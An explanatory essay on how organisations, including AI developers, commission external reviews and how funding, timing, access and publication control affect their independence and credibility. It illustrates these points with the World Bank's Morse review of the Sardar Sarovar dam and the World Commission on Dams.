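# Independence and credibility of external reviews commissioned by AI developers

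## What a commissioned review is and what the commissioner controls

A commissioned review is an outside examination of an organisation that the organisation itself requests. The organisation that requests the review is its commissioner, and whoever pays for it is its funder. These are often the same, though a bank can request a review that several governments then finance. Development banks, mining companies and, more recently, AI companies have commissioned such reviews, usually when critics were accusing them of causing harm. The reviewer may be one eminent person with a small staff, a law firm that interviews directors in private, a commission whose members come from opposite sides of the dispute, or a technical team that tests a product. An inquiry that a court or regulator orders is not a commissioned review, because the organisation under examination has no say in whether it happens.

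AI developers are companies that train large AI models from scratch or substantially extend them, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind. Evaluators are outside organisations that test those models or examine the developers' safety work. Most private evaluators are small non-profits with a speciality. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies how much models can do on their own, Apollo Research looks for deception, and SecureBio assesses biological risks. Britain has a government evaluator, the AI Security Institute. Auditors check an organisation against a stated standard, as financial auditors do with company accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the specialised AI evaluators had only a few hundred full-time staff in total, and judged that the thorough kind of auditing it proposes did not yet exist at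 AI developers. Several of its many authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, so they may have an interest in recommending more of them.

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it, such as testing whether a model can write working attack code. An audit also needs something to check against. A qualified party works systematically through an organisation's records, technology and claims to assure others that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. A commissioned review is a looser category. It may include evaluations and may amount to an audit, but the reviewer may also have no standard to apply, and may recommend what the organisation should do next. Some evaluations are not commissioned reviews, such as an academic's test of a public chatbot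 done without asking the company.

### Why an organisation pays for one

People who distrust an organisation have little reason to accept what it says about itself. Brundage and colleagues point to a conflict within AI developers, which compete on speed and market position while also deciding whether their own systems are too risky to release. Safety staff can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. Outside reviewers have no launch to protect, and may also know things the company does not. British and American government institutes have tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed.

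Companies also commission reviews for commercial reasons. A good external report can reassure a government buyer or an insurer, and may serve in court as evidence that the company took reasonable care. It also distinguishes a careful company from a careless one that makes the same claims at lower cost. A less flattering motive is delay, since a company that has announced a review can respond to awkward questions by saying that it is waiting for the findings.

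An organisation that commissions an external review is paying for an outsider's freedom to reach an unwelcome conclusion, but it also holds most of the means of limiting that freedom. The reviewer's fee, access to evidence and next job may all depend on the party under review. A contract that pays the same sum whatever the reviewer finds removes only the crudest form of the problem, because the reviewer may still expect a harsh report to lose them the next contract. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what happens when financial auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies some 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An evaluator of the most advanced AI systems would struggle to stay under that threshold because so few developers build them.

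Refusing payment does not by itself make a reviewer independent. METR told readers of one of its reports that it takes no payment from AI companies, but that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them, according to NPR's September 2026 news report *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

Reputation is the main incentive for evaluators to be strict, because approval from an evaluator known to approve everything has no value. This incentive works only if outsiders can tell strict evaluators from lax ones, which is hard because most AI evaluations take place under confidential contracts. There is little direct evidence on which payment arrangements work better. Brundage and colleagues cite a rare exception, an experiment with pollution auditors in India, where audited firms usually paid their auditors.

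### Six controls

A commissioner can influence a review without asking for edits through budget control, the power to set, release, move or stop the review's money. For example, a commissioner that pays in instalments can delay the next payment after reading a critical draft, causing the reviewer to drop field visits that would have supported the draft's findings.

The commissioner selects the reviewer. A company can read evaluators' past reports and hire one that has never found a serious problem. Brundage and colleagues call this shopping for favourable auditors, and want standard contract terms partly to prevent it.

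When an eminent person leads a review, as Emil Salim did when the World Bank reviewed its oil, gas and mining business from 2001 to 2004, that person answers for the conclusions, but a secretariat organises the evidence and drafts text. If the secretariat's members are on loan from the commissioner and expect to return to it, they may put an awkward submission in an annex when it belongs in the main findings.

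Timing covers when a review starts, how long it lasts, and whether it ends before the decision it should inform. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice.

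Reviewers of dams and mines would recognize these four controls. Access to evidence matters there too, but a dam reviewer can visit the valley and talk to residents, while nobody can examine an unreleased AI model unless the developer allows it. Most evaluators get black-box access, meaning they can send the model questions and read its answers, as any customer could, but cannot see its internal workings. A developer can also supply only the finished product with its safeguards switched on, so the evaluator never learns what the model would do if those safeguards failed.

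Brundage and colleagues grade assurance on four levels, which depend heavily on the auditor's access. At the lowest level, an auditor spends a few weeks, takes the company's statements largely at face value, and cannot detect intentional concealment. At the next, the auditor spends months and relies mainly on direct evidence, which can expose cherry-picked test results or a gap between written policy and practice, but not a sophisticated fraud. They estimate that the lowest level costs $300,000 to $600,000 and the next $1 million or more, though they call these figures very uncertain. They do not think the top two levels are feasible yet. If a company refuses access without good reason, they want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do.

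Control of publication is the power to decide what outsiders read and when, including any right to redact a report before it appears. A developer can publish an evaluator's finding of no serious danger and leave out the passage explaining how little the evaluator could test. Developers usually describe outside testing in system cards, the documents that accompany new models, and Brundage and colleagues found that these often omit the methods and sometimes do not name the evaluator. Some secrecy is legitimate, because test questions about biological weapons could help an attacker, and a developer's engineers who have seen the questions can train the next model to pass. Brundage and colleagues therefore accept redacted public reports, provided that the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator see the full text.

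A commissioner does not need to use all six controls to limit a review. Even a distinguished reviewer with a generous budget can learn little in four days with access only to a chat interface.

### Independence, credibility and effect

Independence is the reviewer's freedom to investigate, reach conclusions and publish without the commissioner's control. Credibility depends on the audience, and above all on whether people with opposing interests believe the findings. Effect is what the commissioner does afterwards. A review often has some of these without the others. Critics may not believe a reviewer who has complete freedom if they had no part in choosing the reviewer. Both sides may accept a report that the commissioner then ignores. And a company's internal audit team, which Brundage and colleagues consider too dependent to reassure outsiders, can find a fault and get it repaired within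 a week.

Financial auditors distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. *A Refresher on Auditor Independence* (TXCPA, 2026), from the Texas accountants' society, defines the first as the auditor's own objectivity and impartiality during the audit, and the second as avoiding situations that a reasonable and informed third party would see as compromising that objectivity. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires both. Under its rule on accountants, the SEC (2021) will not recognise an auditor as independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would doubt the auditor's capacity for impartial judgement. It looks first at whether a relationship gives auditor and client a mutual or conflicting interest, has auditors checking their own work, or puts them in the position of the client's managers, employees or advocates. A secretariat on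 loan from the commissioner would fail such a test.

The appearance of independence matters too, because outsiders cannot directly observe independence itself, which the SEC described as a mental state in the release accompanying its 2000 auditor rules. For example, outsiders cannot know what the embedded evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture will be thinking when they work inside Anthropic's offices and systems, but they can know that Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to business customers. In a 1984 opinion quoted in the SEC's *Background Information* (2000), the US Supreme Court said that it is not enough for financial statements to be accurate, because "the public must also perceive them as being accurate."

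How strictly independence rules should apply to AI reviews is disputed, or at least involves trade-offs. The SEC bars an auditor from holding any direct investment in a client. Brundage and colleagues would apply that rule to the lead auditor but let other team members own shares in the developer if they disclose them, because so many experts own some and the pool is small. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. For such cases, the GAO, the audit office of Congress, has US government auditors identify each threat to independence and apply a safeguard to it. It also supplies wording for disclosing a threat that no safeguard can reduce to an acceptable level.

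Passing the appearance test does not guarantee credibility. The SEC's reasonable investor is calm and fully informed, but opponents of a dam or an AI company may be neither.

### What a favourable report is worth

How much a favourable review should raise confidence in a system's safety depends on how often the reviewer clears unsafe systems. Suppose that 100 of 200 AI systems are safe, so that someone who knows nothing else about a system should put the chance that it is safe at 50%. A reviewer examines all 200 and reports "safe" for 90 of the safe ones and 20 of the unsafe ones. Of these 110 favourable reports, 90 are right, so a favourable report raises the chance that a system is safe to about 82%. If the reviewer instead cleared 80 of the unsafe systems, 90 of the 170 favourable reports would be right, and a favourable report would raise the chance only to about 53%.

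Even an unbiased evaluator will clear most of the unsafe systems if it has too little time or no access to the model's dangerous version. Good access has limits too. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from test results about a model outside the settings of the test.

In the same example, suppose the reviewer is the strict one, but the public thinks it equally likely that the reviewer is the lax one. The public should then expect 50 wrong clearances among the unsafe systems, and a favourable report should raise its confidence that a system is safe to only about 64%. This doubt about the reviewer removes more than half of the confidence the report would have added if the public had known the reviewer was strict.

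If the commissioner can withhold unfavourable reports, a favourable report from a single strict review still supports an 82% chance that the system is safe. What outsiders can infer from a missing report changes first. The strict reviewer gives unfavourable reports on 10 safe systems and 80 unsafe ones, so if everyone knows that a review took place and no report appears, the chance that the system is safe is about 11%. Few outsiders know whether a review took place. If commissioners had only half of the systems reviewed and outsiders don't know which half, a system without a report was either never reviewed or had its report withheld, and the chance that it is safe is about 38%. A commissioner who announces a review before it begins removes this uncertainty.

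The damage is worse when the commissioner can order several reviews and publish only the best. With three strict reviewers, an unsafe system has a 49% chance of getting at least one favourable report, and a reader who sees that report and knows how it was selected should be only about 67% confident that the system is safe. With ten, 89 of the 100 unsafe systems get at least one, and the reader's confidence should fall to 53%, the same as after a favourable report from the lax reviewer, even though all ten reviewers were strict and honest. A reader who does not know about the other nine reviews will remain 82% confident. The calculation assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent. If the same missing evidence misleads all ten, extra reviews produce fewer new favourable reports, and the commissioner gains less by ordering them.

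## The Morse review of the Sardar Sarovar dam, 1991–1992

In 1985 the World Bank agreed to lend India $450 million for the Sardar Sarovar dam and its canals on the Narmada river. The planned dam, 455 feet high, and its 280-mile main canal would bring water to the dry west of the country and electricity to three states. Supporters said that 40 million people could benefit. The reservoir would flood some or all of the land of 245 villages in Gujarat, Maharashtra and Madhya Pradesh, and the reservoir and canal together would affect at least 240,000 people. These figures come from a press release by the team that later reviewed the project, which is attached to the World Bank memo *Morse Commission and Environmental Defense Fund Press Conferences* (1992).

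*Muddy waters* (Wade, 2021), a chapter in Koch-Weser and Guggenheim's *Social Development in the World Bank*, describes how protests over the people the dam would displace forced the Bank to act. In India, the Narmada Bachao Andolan (Save the Narmada Movement), led by the social worker Medha Patkar, wanted the dam stopped. Abroad, the British charity Oxfam and the American Environmental Defense Fund lobbied legislators. In 1989, six members of the US Congress warned the Bank's president, Barber Conable, that the United States might contribute nothing to the Bank's fund for cheap loans to poor countries. Japan froze its aid for the dam's turbines in 1990. At the end of that year, Patkar and several others began a fast to the death. John Clark of Oxfam spent a night on the phone between Washington and India, and by the end of it the Bank's head of operations, Moeen Qureshi, had agreed to an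 independent review.

The Bank's executive directors, who represent its member governments, had their own reasons to want an independent review. They depended on briefings from the India Department, the staff responsible for the loan. In 1990 the department quoted Oxfam's comments on progress in Gujarat to the directors but left out its comments on the lack of progress in the other two states. Oxfam sent the directors the full text.

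### How Morse and Berger came to lead it

The Bank assigned Thomas Blinkhorn of the India Department, who thought the dam was a good investment under attack from ill-informed critics, to set up the review. The prominent people he approached turned him down. Conable, who was in a hurry in the last months of his presidency, then persuaded Bradford Morse to lead the review. Morse was a former colleague in Congress who had since run the United Nations Development Programme. He was in poor health and accepted on the understanding that others would do most of the work.

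The choice of deputy therefore mattered more than usual. Lori Udall of the Environmental Defense Fund organised a letter-writing campaign for Thomas Berger, a Canadian jurist known for defending the rights of indigenous peoples. Eveline Herfkens, the Dutch executive director, proposed him. Blinkhorn, who knew Berger's reputation, interviewed and recommended him because he wanted the Bank to look scrupulously impartial. Conable later warned Morse that Berger and his team might prejudge the issue. Morse reminded Conable that he had promised the review absolute independence, and Wade reports that Conable backed off.

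### The terms

Udall and Clark briefed the team on what to ask of the Bank. The terms the team obtained allowed it to see every project file held by the Bank and the Indian government, travel in the valley, meet Indian campaigners, and publish its results without Bank editing. They also gave it seven months, later extended to nine, and barred its members from working for the Bank afterwards. Its separate budget came from the president's contingency fund and grew from $400,000 to about $1 million.

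Berger had also made his own appointment conditional on picking his team and receiving $1,500 a day, a rate the Bank's head of consultants' services strongly opposed. Morse told reporters that the Bank had paid for the study, which cost about $945,000, but that the commission had hired the consultants. The commission had its own chief of staff, Don Gamble, and an office in Ottawa, and no staff on loan from the Bank worked on its evidence or text.

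There is little written record of these terms from the time. The Bank wrote terms of reference that set the review's scope. Conable's successor, Lewis Preston (1991), signed a short letter on 12 September 1991 appointing Berger "at the request of Bradford Morse", but it did not mention money, files or publication. Wade says the panel insisted on the five rules and cites no contract for them. Conable's pledge worked because Morse could remind him of it. If the Bank had broken the terms, the panel's remedy would presumably have been to resign in public, which would have seriously harmed the Bank at that point. Morse's standing therefore gave the panel considerable leverage over the Bank, but not over the government of Gujarat, which wanted nothing to do with the review. The Bank had to press the state's chief minister hard before the panel could visit.

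The Bank did keep control of the scope, asking the panel only to judge its performance on resettlement and the environment against its own policies and loan agreements. Patkar's movement objected, since it also disputed the dam's economics and engineering. The Bank refused to widen the scope, and there are signs that India had agreed to the review only on that condition. A critic outside the movement, writing in India Environment Portal's *A monumental failure* (1992), was also disappointed, having hoped the panel would ask whether a different irrigation system could shrink the reservoir.

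### What the panel found

Morse and Berger presented a report of more than 350 pages on 18 June 1992. On resettlement, they concluded that neither the Bank nor India had properly assessed whom the project would harm. The Bank's policy had entitled displaced people to resettlement since 1980, yet Berger told reporters that most of the 100,000 people in the path of the reservoir would not get the benefits that the Bank's own standards promised. The project had no resettlement provisions for the 140,000 people along the canal when the Bank approved it. Bank staff had sought incremental improvements by pressing the three states for one concession after another while construction continued. The panel judged that continuing this approach, however determined the effort, would fail.

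The environmental finding was similar. The loan agreements required a plan for environmental work by the end of 1985, but there was still none in 1992. India's environment ministry had cleared the project in 1987 on condition that the states complete a set of studies by 1989, and they had completed almost none. The studies were supposed to proceed alongside construction, which the panel said "offends any acceptable notion of ecological or resettlement planning", because the dam would already be there by the time a study found a problem. The panel expected serious losses in a downstream fishery that 6,000 families depended on, and reported that construction was already spreading malaria. It also concluded that the dam and canals would not deliver water as planned. Hydrology was not obviously within its remit, but Morse and Berger later explained that they had to assemble the data themselves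 because there was no environmental assessment to review.

The recommendation was less clear than the findings. Morse said construction should halt and the Bank should "step back" while someone did the missing studies, but also that he was not asking the Bank to stop payments. When the executive directors asked Berger whether he meant suspension or cancellation, they found his reply evasive. Some suspected that Conable had made a deal with Morse to rule out an explicit call for cancellation, but Conable denied this to Wade. In *There are no new insights in the Morse committee's recommendations*, the legal activist Vasudha Dhagamwar ridiculed the advice that the Bank use its "good offices" with Gujarat, asking since when good offices had any teeth.

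### Objections

Members of the India Department called the panel unqualified. They said it knew nothing of India or development, had reached its conclusions in advance, and was a captive of the campaigners. They also said it had interviewed none of the core project team. If so, that was a real failing, since those engineers could have answered the hydrological points directly. The panel's core members did have close contact with the campaigners. They often spoke to Udall by telephone and spent three hours with her on their first visit to the Bank. Staff also complained that outsiders had read the Bank's policy guidelines literally, which partly supports the panel's case because it implies that the staff had not.

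The Government of Gujarat's *No Cancelling Tomorrow* (1992) appeared two months after the report and criticized both the report and its call to "step back". The government's separate *Comments on the Report of the Independent Review Session* (1992) responded to the resettlement findings site by site. The two sides also disagreed about a principle, which fieldwork could not settle. During the review, Gujarat had told the panel that farmers along the canal "have always been ready for slight sacrifice" for a project that would benefit the wider community. A reporter raised a similar point with Berger, asking why 100,000 people should weigh so heavily against 40 million. Berger answered that displaced people had a right under international standards to regain the living standard they had lost, and that India and the Bank had helped to develop those standards.

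An evaluation by the Bank's own staff three years later gives some evidence of who was right. In the World Bank's *Memorandum to Executive Directors on the Sardar Sarovar Dam and Power Project* (1995), its Operations Evaluation Department agreed that the Bank had followed neither its resettlement nor its environmental guidelines, and rated its appraisal and supervision unsatisfactory. By then, officials had identified about 41,000 families whom the reservoir would displace, compared with 10,700 in the Bank's original appraisal. The panel had thought that planners underestimated how fast silt would fill the reservoir. Consultants re-examined the rate and agreed, but expected no major problem once India built a second dam upstream. The evaluators still considered the project's basic rationale sound and thought its economic return would probably exceed 10% a year, subject to many uncertainties.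 The panel had not estimated the return, which was outside its terms of reference.

### The Bank's response and India's withdrawal

The Bank sent a 14-person mission to India in July 1992. Management then accepted most of the review's findings but not its advice. In *Next Steps*, a September paper for the executive directors, it proposed to continue with the project, relying on an Indian promise to link the pace of construction to progress on resettlement.

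Morse and Berger, who had by then gone home, read the paper and on 13 October sent Preston a letter, with copies to every executive director. They complained that the paper "ignores or misrepresents the main findings of our Review" (Independent Review, 1992). For example, management had written that only about 24,000 would lose more than a certain share of their land to the canal, but Morse and Berger pointed out that these were families, and so at least 120,000 people. Management had also assured the directors that its staff had discussed the water calculations "at length" with the panel's specialists. According to the letter, a staff member had telephoned one consultant a few times, at first without having read the consultant's report, and never obtained the daily river-flow data behind it.

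The two men offered to meet the directors, but noted that their review "no longer has any formal existence". None of the five terms gave them a role in what the Bank did next or the right to correct its summary of their work.

The board endorsed the continuation that October, on the condition that management would suspend payments if India missed specific benchmarks by 31 March 1993. Progress was uneven, and on 29 March India asked the Bank to cancel the remaining $181.5 million of a $200 million loan. India had already used up a separate credit of $133.3 million. Accounts differ on who ended the arrangement. Wade (2011), in an earlier article also called *Muddy waters*, wrote that the Bank cancelled, and that it had never before ended an agreement over resettlement and the environment. India formally made the request, but it did so two days before a deadline that would probably have led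 to suspension.

The review helped to end the Bank's payments for the dam, but India kept building and told the Bank that it would still meet the agreed standards. By 1995 it had met many of the benchmarks but missed some important ones on resettlement. When Gujarat ordered the dam's gates shut in July 2017, the Bretton Woods Project's *Controversial Sardar Sarovar Project dam set to displace thousands* (2017) estimated that about 250,000 people would lose their homes.

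The review had more lasting effects on the Bank itself. Preston ordered an internal task force to examine the Bank's operations, and it too reached damning conclusions. The day the Morse report was released, the Environmental Defense Fund had called for a permanent appeals body with access to Bank documents and a budget of perhaps $5 million a year. The Inspection Panel, which emerged in 1994, did much of what the campaigners wanted. People who believe that a Bank-supported project has harmed them can complain to it without going through their own government. Herfkens recalled in the World Bank Inspection Panel (2018) anniversary history that after Narmada "there was no way to avoid the Inspection Panel". The Bank later turned to a commission drawn from all sides, the World Commission on Dams (1998–2000), to address the wider argument over large dams. In 2001 it went back to a single eminent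 reviewer for its oil, gas and mining business.

### Whether the terms explain the candour

The five terms were themselves a result of pressure on the Bank, so they do not fully explain the bluntness of the report. Without a threat to its funding, the Bank would have had little reason to grant them, and the people who advised the panel on what to demand were leading the campaign. Pressure also mattered after publication. In September 1992, about 250 organisations signed a full-page newspaper advertisement calling on the Bank to withdraw. The Bank's general counsel suppressed a colleague's memorandum setting out ample legal grounds for suspension or cancellation, but somebody leaked it, and several executive directors later relied on it.

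The reviewers' careers matter too. Morse had already held the top job at a large agency and was unwell, so he lost nothing by being banned from Bank employment. He joked to reporters that he wasn't sure the Bank would ask for another study. Berger was known for his work on indigenous rights, and a soft report would probably have hurt his reputation more than a harsh one. That record both worried Conable, who feared prejudgement, and pleased the campaigners. The choice of Berger may have affected the report's tone as much as any rule on publication did.

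The Bank already had much of the evidence. The panel wrote that the Bank's own internal documents were the richest source on India's resettlement problems. A Bank mission in 1987 had recommended threatening India with cancellation. In 1989 Thayer Scudder, a resettlement consultant, visited the valley for the Bank, found that conditions had seriously worsened since 1985, and called for a temporary or permanent end to payments. The head of the agricultural unit in the Bank's Delhi office put parts of Scudder's text into the mission's report, reversed his conclusion and named him as joint author. Scudder had his name removed. The Bank told India it was satisfied and withdrew its threat of suspension.

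Scudder worked on the same project as Morse and Berger, with much the same evidence, and was as candid as they were without any of their terms of engagement. But he did not control his text, and his conclusion was lost in Bank editing. The Morse panel had the right to publish without Bank editing, which protected its conclusions, and its access to the files let it find earlier warnings like his. This comparison suggests that the terms did less to make the reviewers frank than to get their frank conclusions to the board and the public intact. It is only one comparison, though, and the campaign was also much bigger by 1992 than it had been in 1989.

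## The World Commission on Dams, 1998–2000

Morse and Berger examined one project, but the dispute over large dams continued around the world. *A Watershed in Global Governance* (Dubash, Dupar et al., 2001) traces how it led to the World Commission on Dams. In 1994, 326 groups from 44 countries called on the World Bank to stop funding large dams until, among other conditions, people with no stake in the outcome had reviewed every large dam it had funded. The Bank instead used its own Operations Evaluation Department, which also reassessed Sardar Sarovar. The department did a desk study of 50 Bank-funded dams and concluded in 1996 that the benefits of the large majority outweighed their costs.

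The Bank kept the full study internal, but copies leaked. The International Rivers Network, a Californian group that coordinated opposition to dams, pointed out that only 13 of the 50 dams were acceptable under the Bank's current policies. The department had rated another 24 "potentially acceptable", assuming that somebody would remedy the damage. Critics replied that this rarely happened after construction. They dismissed the study as "partial and inadequate", in the words of the Bretton Woods Project's *World Commission report has far-reaching implications* (2000). Forty-nine organisations asked the Bank's president for a commission that all sides could respect.

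The assessment by Dubash and colleagues is the main source on how the commission worked. Three non-governmental organisations produced it: the World Resources Institute in the United States, Lokayan in India and the Lawyers' Environmental Action Team in Tanzania. Over two years they interviewed ten of the commission's members and attended many of its meetings. They had some ties to the commission, since the World Resources Institute had a seat on its advisory forum and the commission paid to translate and distribute their findings. The institute kept its forum work separate from the assessment, and private foundations paid for almost all of the research.

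### Two convenors

The Bank had a partnership with IUCN, the World Conservation Union, but one Bank official admitted that it had "no substance". Dams gave the partners something to work on. IUCN agreed to help organise a workshop if it discussed how to choose between ways of supplying water and energy, rather than how to build better dams, and if the convenors invited everyone from the most radical activists to the most conservative businesses.

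Each convenor attracted people the other could not. Campaigners would not have come to a meeting run by the Bank alone, and a Bank official told the assessors that the Bank "couldn't imagine a serious partnership" with the International Rivers Network. Companies came because the Bank's backing mattered to private investors in poor countries, and because protests were making dams slow and expensive to build.

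Thirty-nine people attended the workshop in Gland, Switzerland, in April 1997. To the surprise of many, they agreed to create an independent commission that would review large dams everywhere, not just the Bank's, and write standards for future ones. It would have a secretariat and an advisory forum, and would last two years.

### How the members were agreed

The workshop left the choice of members to an interim group of six Bank and five IUCN staff, who were to draw on the other participants for "advice and support". The interim group thought this meant consultation, while the campaigners thought it meant a share in the decision.

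Industry and campaigners managed to agree on Kader Asmal, South Africa's water minister, as chair. He had approved part of a huge dam scheme in Lesotho, which reassured industry and worried campaigners, but he also had a distinguished record in the struggle against apartheid. Campaigners accepted him on the tacit understanding that his deputy would be someone they trusted completely.

Campaigners called the interim group's first list of ten members an insult because it included several people they saw as supporters of dams but nobody who directly represented displaced communities. They threatened to leave, and the interim group and Asmal threatened to continue without them. Asmal finally said he would resign unless the two sides agreed. The convenors then let a few representatives of the opposing interests join the selection, and in January 1998, three months late, this larger group settled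 on 12 names. The main addition was Medha Patkar, who had led the protests against Sardar Sarovar.

Patkar served on the commission with Göran Lindahl, chief executive of the engineering company ABB. Jan Veltrop, a former president of the dam builders' professional association, the International Commission on Large Dams (ICOLD), joined soon afterwards. Thayer Scudder, the consultant, was also a member. A Bank official had rewritten his criticism of Sardar Sarovar as praise. They all served as individuals. When asked whether she represented a group, one member answered "yes and no" because she spoke for a constituency's point of view but did not report back to it on everything she said.

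This balanced membership prevented the convenors from hand-picking sympathetic reviewers, because each side had some say over the list. The arrangement worked best for the sides that were organised. Campaigners coordinated their nominations across several countries and got people they trusted. Companies competed with one another and mostly took little notice until late in the process. ICOLD's first nominee withdrew after one meeting because members received no consultancy fees, and some in the association did not fully trust his replacement, Veltrop.

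The commission balanced interests overall, with engineers and supporters of dams among its members, but its two Indian members, Patkar and the diplomat L. C. Jain, were both critical of dams. Indian water officials judged the commission by these two members and concluded that it was biased.

### Separating it from the Bank

Morse and Berger had obtained their independence by insisting on promises from the Bank, whereas the new commission was a separate institution. The Bank had no seat on it, and the interim group never considered nominating a Bank official because the main campaigning groups would have walked out. The Bank belonged instead to the forum, a consultative body of 68 organisations from 36 countries that included ministries, utilities, builders, campaigners and groups of displaced people. The forum could comment on the commission's work but not direct it.

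The secretariat worked in Cape Town. Some members had wanted to conduct their own regional reviews, supported by a small office. Asmal argued that only a single programme would carry enough weight with both sides, and this required a large staff. Outsiders therefore began to scrutinise the staff as closely as the members. The secretary-general, Achim Steiner, came from IUCN and had helped to organise the Gland workshop. Industry complained about the number of former IUCN people, and campaigners about the number from development agencies. Both complaints had some basis, since three of the senior staff had long experience at IUCN and four at development agencies. This does not show that they slanted the work, but they relied on old contacts when hiring consultants.

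The commission received money from 53 contributors, according to its final report, *Dams and Development* (2000). The accounts reproduced by Dubash and colleagues add up to income of about $9.4 million from May 1998 to April 2001, against a projected budget of just under $10 million. The largest contributor was the UN Environment Programme, which gave almost $1.4 million, or 15%. The Bank gave $1.1 million, or about 12%, which was more than the whole Morse review had cost. Industry gave about $917,000, or 10%, while campaigning groups and charitable foundations together gave 2%. Most of the rest came from the aid agencies of rich countries.

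The cost was spread so widely that no donor could easily have ended the work by withdrawing. The Bank's role was larger than its 12% share suggests, because aid agencies paid through a trust fund that the Bank had set up. Dubash and colleagues found no dispute about the funding, although I would have expected this arrangement to cause one, since people fought over almost everything else in the process.

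The commission also had a rule against conditions on gifts. Some donors nevertheless gave money for particular purposes, although the final report describes all of the commission's money as "untied". Britain wanted its money to support British participation, so the secretariat assigned it to British staff in its accounts. The Asian Development Bank gave money for consultations in Asia. The Inter-American Development Bank went further when it paid for part of a survey of dams through a Norwegian trust fund. According to the commission's staff, the bank chose a Norwegian consulting firm itself and added its own questions. The bank said it had ended up managing more of the work than it wanted to. The commission turned away one donor that wanted to attach conditions, and accepted the money after the donor dropped them.

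Fundraising also affected the forum. Several members said they had joined after the commission approached them for money. Some members saw a connection, but contributing was not a condition of membership, since at least one organisation refused and was still invited. Dubash and colleagues concluded that these episodes did not substantially change the commission's work.

Pooled funding protected the commission from the influence of any one funder, but it made the timing of income less certain. The secretariat did not know for months whether it would meet its fundraising target, and the search for money distracted staff and delayed studies.

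The commission expected to close when it published its report, and did so after about two and a half years, so it had no reason to please the Bank in the hope of another contract. But its staff and consultants still needed work afterwards, some of it probably from development agencies. The commission held the copyright in the report, which the London publisher Earthscan issued.

### The evidence

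The world had more than 45,000 large dams, but there was little systematic data on how they had performed. The commission studied eight dams or river basins in depth, including Grand Coulee in the United States, Kariba on the border of Zambia and Zimbabwe, and Tarbela in Pakistan. It added reports on India and China, a briefing on Russia, 17 reviews of subjects such as resettlement and flood control, and a survey of 125 dams to check the case studies against a larger group. It also received 947 submissions from over 80 countries, and 1,400 people took part in four regional consultations. Altogether it looked at about 1,000 dams, some of them only briefly.

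The commission compared dams with the targets their own promoters had set, so supporters could not easily complain that opponents had chosen the test. Its members did not begin with an agreed definition of a successful dam. Campaigners had attacked the Bank's staff study over what counted as "acceptable", and a commission this divided would probably have broken up over the same question.

For most case studies, the secretariat hired experts from the country concerned and held one public meeting on what they should study and another on their draft. Tonga chiefs made a long journey from Zambia to take part in the Kariba study. For the Grand Coulee study, a team led by university engineers set out where local people agreed and disagreed, and a wide range of them praised its work. In Pakistan, by contrast, local campaigners thought the consultants were too close to the dam industry and refused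 an invitation to join the study. They still brought displaced people to the review meeting, which significantly changed the final draft.

The Pak Mun dam in Thailand tested the commission's independence from the Bank, which had helped to finance the dam. The study team found that the dam had damaged fishing communities far more than planners had foreseen and had not paid for itself. The Bank and Thailand's electricity authority rejected the findings, saying that the team had calculated the return with the wrong model. The Bank could not stop the study, but neither it nor the authority gave the commission the models needed to support their objection and settle the dispute.

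The commission also gave way to people who had no formal control over it. When ICOLD learned from an internal document that Turkey's controversial Ataturk dam was on the shortlist, it objected, and the secretariat quickly chose to study another Turkish dam instead. At the Turkish review meeting, government officials refused to discuss resettlement or ethnic minorities. China declined a full case study and would not release basic data on its 22,000 large dams, almost half the world's total. The commission surveyed 125 dams but obtained permission to publish the raw data on only 50.

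The commission refused to study dams still under dispute, although the Cree people in Canada and a Brazilian movement of displaced people each asked it to examine one. Dubash and colleagues thought this was wise, because a verdict on a disputed dam would have driven away one side or the other. Some campaigners resented the refusal because they had joined hoping for help with those disputes.

### The findings and the signatures

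The final report concluded that dams had made "an important and significant contribution to human development", but that too often they had done unacceptable and unnecessary harm to people and nature. Irrigation dams typically missed their physical targets and did not recover their costs. Hydropower dams came closer to their targets but also tended to fall short. Large dams often finished late and over budget. The commission estimated that they had displaced between 40 and 80 million people, a wide range because records were poor.

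The commission recommended that planners identify everyone whose rights a project would affect or who would bear its risks, and negotiate with them. It also recommended that planners consider alternatives before settling on a dam, and that indigenous peoples be able to give or refuse informed consent. It added detailed criteria and guidelines for applying these recommendations.

Patkar and Lindahl signed the same report, which stated that dams had brought great benefits and had harmed millions of people. Their signatures were informative because Patkar's interests went against acknowledging the benefits and Lindahl's against acknowledging the harm. This made the findings harder to dismiss as the work of a captured panel, the charge that Bank staff had made against Morse and Berger. But any member could withhold a signature, which limited what the report could say, and members admitted in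 their foreword that they had not "emerged completely of one mind".

Patkar, who had been unable to attend the last meeting, added a comment at the end of the report. The foreword, which carries her name with those of the other eleven commissioners, describes the comment as her "additional views" on the findings and recommendations. She did not refuse to join the consensus, though people often call the comment a dissent.

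China's member, Shen Guoyi, did not sign the report. An official at the water ministry, she had resigned early in 2000, citing her health. Her ministry had come to suspect that the commission opposed dams, and some officials believed the commission was judging the Three Gorges project. The commission said they were mistaken.

### Trust without ownership

Nelson Mandela launched the report in London in November 2000. Engineers, contractors and campaigners welcomed its emphasis on openness, according to ENR's *Dam Commission's Report Draws Broad Support*. But one association, quoted in edie's *Nelson Mandela and World Commission on Dams launch ‘landmark’ report*, said that the displacement estimates rested on inadequately researched data and that the alternatives to dams could not meet the needs of another three billion people by 2050. Campaigners wanted the Bank and other lenders to halt all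 support for dams until they had fully implemented the report's recommendations.

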